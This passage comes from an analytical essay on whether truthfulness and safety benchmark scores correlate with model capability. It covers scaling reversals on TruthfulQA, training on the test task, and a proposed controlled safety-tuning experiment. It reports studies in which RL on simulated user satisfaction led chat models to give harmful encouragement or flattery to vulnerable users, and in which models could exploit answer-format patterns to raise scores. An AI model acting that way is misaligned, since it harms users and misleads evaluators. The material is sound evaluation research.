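Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the relation depends on scale. The paper covers 63 base models from 16 families and compares MC1 with HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. In 14 families, this slope is said to be negative among small models and positive among large ones, with a turning size that differs by family:

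| Family | Models | Turning size, billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |

The correlation of −0.989 between the two scores in the Pythia family covers all eight models, including two with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, although the abstract attributes it to models below the turning size. The reported p-value of 0.00004 confirms that the larger models are included, because a permutation test on the six smaller models can't give less than 1 in 720, or about 0.001. A correlation so close to −1 leaves little room for a reversal among the two largest. The 95 per cent interval for Pythia's turning size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, past the largest model, so the sign may never have changed within this family.

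Other model families raise similar doubts. Amin gives correlations of about −0.98 for BLOOM, Cerebras and GPT-Neo, apparently across all their sizes, although the relation in each family is supposed to turn positive at 1.7 billion parameters or less. OPT's turning size is about that of its smallest model, so the relation should be positive across nearly the whole family, but the overall correlation is −0.43.

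Most families are also too small for this analysis. A family needs at least three models to show a change of sign, since two give only one slope. The paper's table of representative families covers seven of the 16 families and 39 models, which leaves 24 models for the other nine families. Even with three models, as in the Falcon family, two slopes with random signs would go from negative to positive one time in four. Each slope is also noisy. On 817 questions, the difference between two models scoring around 30 per cent has a sampling error of roughly 2 points, or somewhat less because they answer the same questions.

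Amin presents OLMo, one of the 14 families, as independent confirmation. Its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1 per cent between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. A single slope of zero is equally compatible with a turning point and with no relation between the scores. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the predicted boundary, so OLMo isn't an independent test of it.

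The evidence for a positive relation among larger models is partly circular. Amin sorts models into groups by the sign of their slope, then reports a correlation of 0.71 in the group with positive slopes. Selecting models with positive slopes makes a positive correlation likely even if the signs are random.

Finally, all the reversals involve TruthfulQA. HellaSwag correlated positively with the three other benchmarks in the analysis at nearly every model size, so the pattern could be specific to TruthfulQA rather than a general feature of truthfulness. Amin's extension to leading models compares a coding test with a science test and includes no measure of truthfulness.

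The decline among small models looks more solid, because it agrees with the 2021 paper and appears in newer families. Scores still fell with size in the Pythia and Cerebras models, which came out in early 2023. That was within a few months of the first models in Ren and colleagues' panel, where the overall relation was strongly positive, so release date alone doesn't determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

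### Weighing the explanations

Size explains much of the pattern but can't explain all of it. The largest GPT-3 model was far larger than every turning size in Amin's table, yet it was the least truthful of its family on the full set of questions. The turning sizes also vary by a factor of about 60. Amin attributes this variation to architecture and training data, and reports no negative phase in the Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers curated their data more heavily. But those families differ from the others in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

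The best evidence for post-training comes from early Anthropic models trained to behave as if prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. The largest models returned to positive scaling with this training but, according to Lin and colleagues, repeated the original decline without it. Both versions came from the same developer, so differences in pretraining are an unlikely explanation, although each trend again rested on three models.

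But by 2024, post-training wasn't necessary for a positive correlation, because base models also showed one, at 0.70. The correlation for chat models was 0.81, a difference of only about 0.9 standard errors, assuming the panels are independent. TruthfulQA scores rose faster with capability in chat models, with a slope of 38.2 compared with 30.8 in base models, but Ren and colleagues calculated the two capability scales separately.

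The format of the multiple-choice version could explain some of its correlation with capability. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions, by using patterns in the answers. If more capable models are better at picking up such patterns, their scores would rise without any gain in truthfulness. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a replacement in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, though they say that models do not seem to exploit the weakness much and that past results are probably valid.

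The replacement may not remove the problem. *Judging by the cover* describes a statistical model that can separate true answers from false ones in a two-choice version of TruthfulQA using only six features of their wording, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation.

Exposure to the TruthfulQA questions is well documented, but probably not for the models that matter here. Ren and colleagues' chat panel consists of official releases from eight developers and includes no community-merged models. These developers may have trained on the same questions, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and contaminated preference data can't explain the correlation among base models. On the leaderboard, contamination may even have weakened the correlation, because 7-billion-parameter models with unusually high TruthfulQA scores would make truthfulness look less dependent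 on capability.

### What data would separate them

A fixed-protocol rerun could settle much of this. Many of the relevant models have public weights, including GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and all those in the 2024 panels. An analyst could run them with one prompt and one capability score, then compare:

- models of similar capability released in different years, which would show whether the relation changed over time or only with capability
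- the base and chat versions of the same model, for the effect of post-training
- the original multiple-choice format, the one with displayed choices, the 2025 version and the generation form, for the effect of the test
- the public questions and newly written ones about other misconceptions, for the effect of exposure

The 2021 paper included reworded questions and found similar scores on them. Repeating that comparison on recent models would be an easy first check for memorised wording.

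Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* already contains answers to each of the 817 questions from 150 models on the first leaderboard. An analyst could add release dates and a capability score, then examine how TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability in each release cohort. If the leaked questions can be identified in the tuning datasets, the analyst could also compute the correlation without those questions. The dataset can't cover the original decline in GPT-3 because OpenAI never released that model's weights.

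The evidence so far supports only a wide range of dates for MC1. The newest model in the 2021 comparison, GPT-J, came out in June 2021, and the latest models in Ren and colleagues' panel came out in April 2024. During those 34 months, the relation between MC1 scores and capability in a typical panel of current models went from negative to strongly positive. Anthropic's models had shown a positive slope by December 2021, while Pythia's slope was still negative in early 2023, so the change happened at different times for different developers. If the sign depends on capability alone, the range only reflects when researchers began testing larger models.

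## What controlled training experiments add

Dates alone can't show that a change in training caused a correlation to change. In controlled experiments, researchers can train copies of the same models in different ways to test whether a given kind of training can produce such a change. These experiments can't show whether developers used that kind of training.

The most relevant experiments concern capability benchmarks and "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of an evaluation's task or format in training without training on the test items themselves. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because the leading benchmarks are multiple-choice.

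### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones (34 and 22 models respectively, by their list of training dates). They chose that month because technical reports from late 2023 onward begin to describe pretraining that takes the test tasks into account. For instance, the developers of Qwen and MAP Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by checking the effect on benchmark scores.

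Newer models might score higher just because developers spent more computation on them. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute as six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). This gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2 70B and 7.2 × 10²³ for the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which trained on more text. They then fitted

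A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c, extra compute makes no difference. Above it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

With invented values of α = 0.15, c = 22, r = 0.25 and θ = 0.07, and logarithms to base 10, an older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and a newer one 0.47. An older model trained with 10²¹ operations should do no better than guessing.

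In the real data, newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tuned all 56 models on the same task data for each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer significant. Results were similar for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, among which the lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

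The researchers also recreated the newer models' lead using only older models. They took older models above a minimum amount of compute and compared each with a copy tuned on task data. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Tuning both groups further reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead under the standard method, which takes the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. When the prompt listed the choices and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching to the first method cut their lead to 0.8 points. Researchers have run TruthfulQA in both formats, so scores in a series that listed the choices could rise because models had been trained on that format.

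Task training may not explain the whole lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that other causes contributed nothing on GSM8K, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so other causes could still account for up to about 6 points. Their estimate assumes that tuning a finished model works like mixing task data into pretraining, and that enough tuning evens out earlier differences.

On some harder tests, tuning only partly evened out the older and newer models. On MMLU Pro, which has ten answer choices, it reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. The tuning data were mostly four-choice questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU Pro questions to four choices as well, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

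### Why November 2023 is not an onset date

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other dates, and then with a split that ignored dates and compared models trained on both English and Chinese with models trained mainly on English:

| Split | Lead on MMLU | Fit (R²) | Lead on GSM8K | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 7.4 points | 0.942 | 15.8 points | 0.898 |
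| November 2023 | 7.3 points | 0.943 | 19.1 points | 0.901 |
| January 2024 | 5.6 points | 0.934 | 14.6 points | 0.891 |
| English and Chinese, against English | 9.2 points | 0.951 | 12.5 points | 0.876 |

R² is the share of variation in accuracy that the fitted equation explains. After tuning, no lead in any row was larger than 1.4 points.

They treat the similar results as a sign that the finding is robust, which is reasonable for a study of whether task training matters. For dating, the similarity is a problem because September and November fit almost equally well, and on MMLU the language split fits better than any of the three dates.

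The language and date groups overlap, but not completely. Baichuan, InternLM and Skywork models were trained on Chinese text before November 2023, while Gemma and Llama 3 were trained mainly on English after that date. Developers may therefore have started task training at different times. If so, a single date for the whole field would be misleading.

### Task training can tighten the link to scale

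The 7-point and 19-point leads are differences in level, so they can't show how task training affects the correlation within a cohort.

Another experiment in the study comes closer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned only the older models, tested them at several stages of tuning, and fitted a straight line between log compute and MMLU accuracy at each stage:

| Task examples seen | Share of variation explained | Correlation | Compute at which scores leave chance level |
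|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

On GSM8K, the share of variance explained rose from 0.52 with no task examples to 0.86 after 320,000 examples. The correlation is the square root of this share.

The models and their compute are the same in every row, so a wider spread of compute can't explain the rise. The last column suggests one mechanism. Before tuning, many of the smaller models were guessing, so differences in compute among them had no effect on their scores. Tuning lowered the threshold by a factor of more than 20, which left fewer models guessing. A safety benchmark that nearly every model fails could come to correlate with capability in the same way if training taught weaker models how to handle the items.

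However, MMLU's correlation with log compute started at 0.79, so the experiment shows a strong correlation becoming stronger rather than a new one appearing. The experiment also uses compute as the predictor rather than a capability score. A safety benchmark may respond differently to tuning because refusing is often easy to learn, so tuning could raise every model's score to the maximum and remove the correlation.

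Every model in the experiment also received the same training, whereas developers adopt a practice at different times. In a hypothetical cohort, safety scores rise by 5 points per standard deviation of capability, with a residual standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a correlation of 0.45. If a random half of the models receive training that adds 20 points, the correlation falls to 0.33, because trained and untrained models of equal capability now differ. It returns to 0.45 when the other half receive the training too. An analyst whose data began midway through this process would see an apparent onset, even though the training never changed the slope.

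### Tuning every model before testing

If unequal preparation distorts comparisons, researchers can prepare all models equally before testing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 tuned models. They measured agreement between two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there were no ties, this means that the share of pairs ranked in the same order rose from 76 to 88 per cent. The first principal component of the scores accounted for 70 per cent of the variation before tuning and 86 per cent after it.

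None of the 24 benchmarks tests behavior such as refusing harmful requests, but one is ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky language questions that Ren and colleagues included among their safety benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared the model rankings on each benchmark with rankings by how well the models predict ordinary text, a rough measure of general capability. For ANLI, the average τ across three collections of text was 0.38 before tuning and 0.73 after.

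This is the most direct evidence that training models equally on a task can make a benchmark from a safety study correlate more strongly with general capability. The evidence is limited, because ANLI tests language understanding more than safe behavior. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks that showed anomalies during tuning, such as no improvement in over 20 per cent of models. Excluding them may have made tuning look more effective than it would be on an arbitrary benchmark.

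The result also complicates dating, because capability scores partly reflect how well developers prepared their models for the capability benchmarks. If preparation becomes more equal over the years, capability scores become less noisy, and their correlation with a safety benchmark can rise even if safety training has not changed. One way to check for this would be to tune every model on the capability tasks before computing its capability score.

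Tuning requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) do without a training set by using reinforcement learning on the test questions. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the other questions 32 times and receives a reward for answers that match the majority, so this stage needs no answer key. After this training, the correlation between models' scores on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

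Wang and Heckel also examined versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions beat the original by an average of 27 points in those researchers' reports. The lead almost vanished once all the models had gone through the procedure, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Differences in how the researchers ran their tests may account for some of the 27 points.

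Models trained on test questions could overfit to them. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a 500-question test. The models scored nearly the same on both halves.

The method would probably not work for safety benchmarks, because rewarding the majority answer strengthens whatever a model already does most often. A model that refuses a harmful request six times in ten would learn to refuse it every time, while one that refuses four times in ten would learn to comply. Something similar happened on a medical test when Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage, and the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its answers.

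### The closest experiment on safety

A brief search found no experiment that tunes models on benchmark-like safety data and measures the effect on the capability correlation. The closest is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). Eshuijs and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Ren and colleagues' panel. The reward was the predicted satisfaction of simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful encouragement or flattery. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat those users than the others.

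With signs turned so that higher means safer, the correlation between capability and safety depended on the setting:

| Setting | Capability correlation |
|---|---|
| Life coach talking to clients about problems such as substance abuse | 0.63 |
| General assistant asked about taking up a harmful habit | −0.90 |
| General assistant asked about politics | −0.76 |

With 11 models, the first figure is barely significant, but the other two are strong. The same training method can therefore leave more capable models either safer or less safe than weaker ones, depending on the situations it rewards. An analyst who knew only that developers had adopted a new training method couldn't predict whether the correlation would rise or fall.

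These results describe a gap that opened up during training, with no equivalent measurement beforehand, so they don't show that training changed an existing correlation. The training also rewarded harmful behavior in some conversations, whereas developers who train for a safety benchmark reward safe answers.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

To test whether safety training can make a flat benchmark correlate with capability, researchers could proceed as follows:

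1. Choose open-weight models released before the benchmark, over a wide range of capability. None of them can have trained on it.
2. Compute one capability score for each model before any tuning, and keep it throughout.
3. Split the benchmark's items at random into a public set and a withheld set.
4. Have people who have seen only the public set write training examples of the same kind and in the same format, with safe answers.
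5. Pair models of similar capability and toss a coin to decide which model of each pair receives this safety tuning. The other receives the same amount of neutral tuning.
6. Test all models on both sets before tuning, at several stages during it and at the end.

The neutral tuning is necessary because tuning on harmless data can itself weaken a model's safety (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). The same paper reports that seemingly trivial changes to the tuning set-up considerably altered safety test results, so each model needs several tuning runs. Testing at several stages would reveal a correlation that rises at first and then disappears as scores reach their maximum.

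The researchers should also include a second test of the same behavior in a different format, because the result can depend on the choice of test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on GSM8K was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent.

With three sets of items, the results could separate several explanations:

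| Where the correlation rises after safety tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Public items only | The training examples followed the public items too closely |
| Public and withheld items | Models learned the task or its format |
| Both of these and the second test | The behavior itself became more closely tied to capability |

In the second case, comparing public and withheld questions would miss the effect of the benchmark's publication. The capability results suggest that this can happen. Newer models also led on GPQA, whose creators restrict access to the test questions, and the lead nearly disappeared after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned all models on other multiple-choice questions.

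The main constraint is the number of models. Detecting a rise in correlation from 0 to 0.4 takes about 91 models in each half, by the calculation used earlier for release cohorts. Researchers can use fewer by giving separate copies of every model each treatment. If models' safety scores under the two treatments correlate at 0.5, about 47 models are enough, fewer than the 61 in Zhang and colleagues' study. The computing time also seems manageable, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed roughly 10,000 hours on H100 processors to tune all their models, much of it on larger datasets than this experiment would require.

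A positive result would show that safety training can produce an onset. To link safety training to an actual onset, the researchers would have to add models released after the benchmark and give the older and newer cohorts the same safety tuning. If unequal safety training had caused the change, the slope and residual spread should then be about the same in both cohorts. If the cohorts still differed, either the tuning was insufficient or something else contributed to the change.
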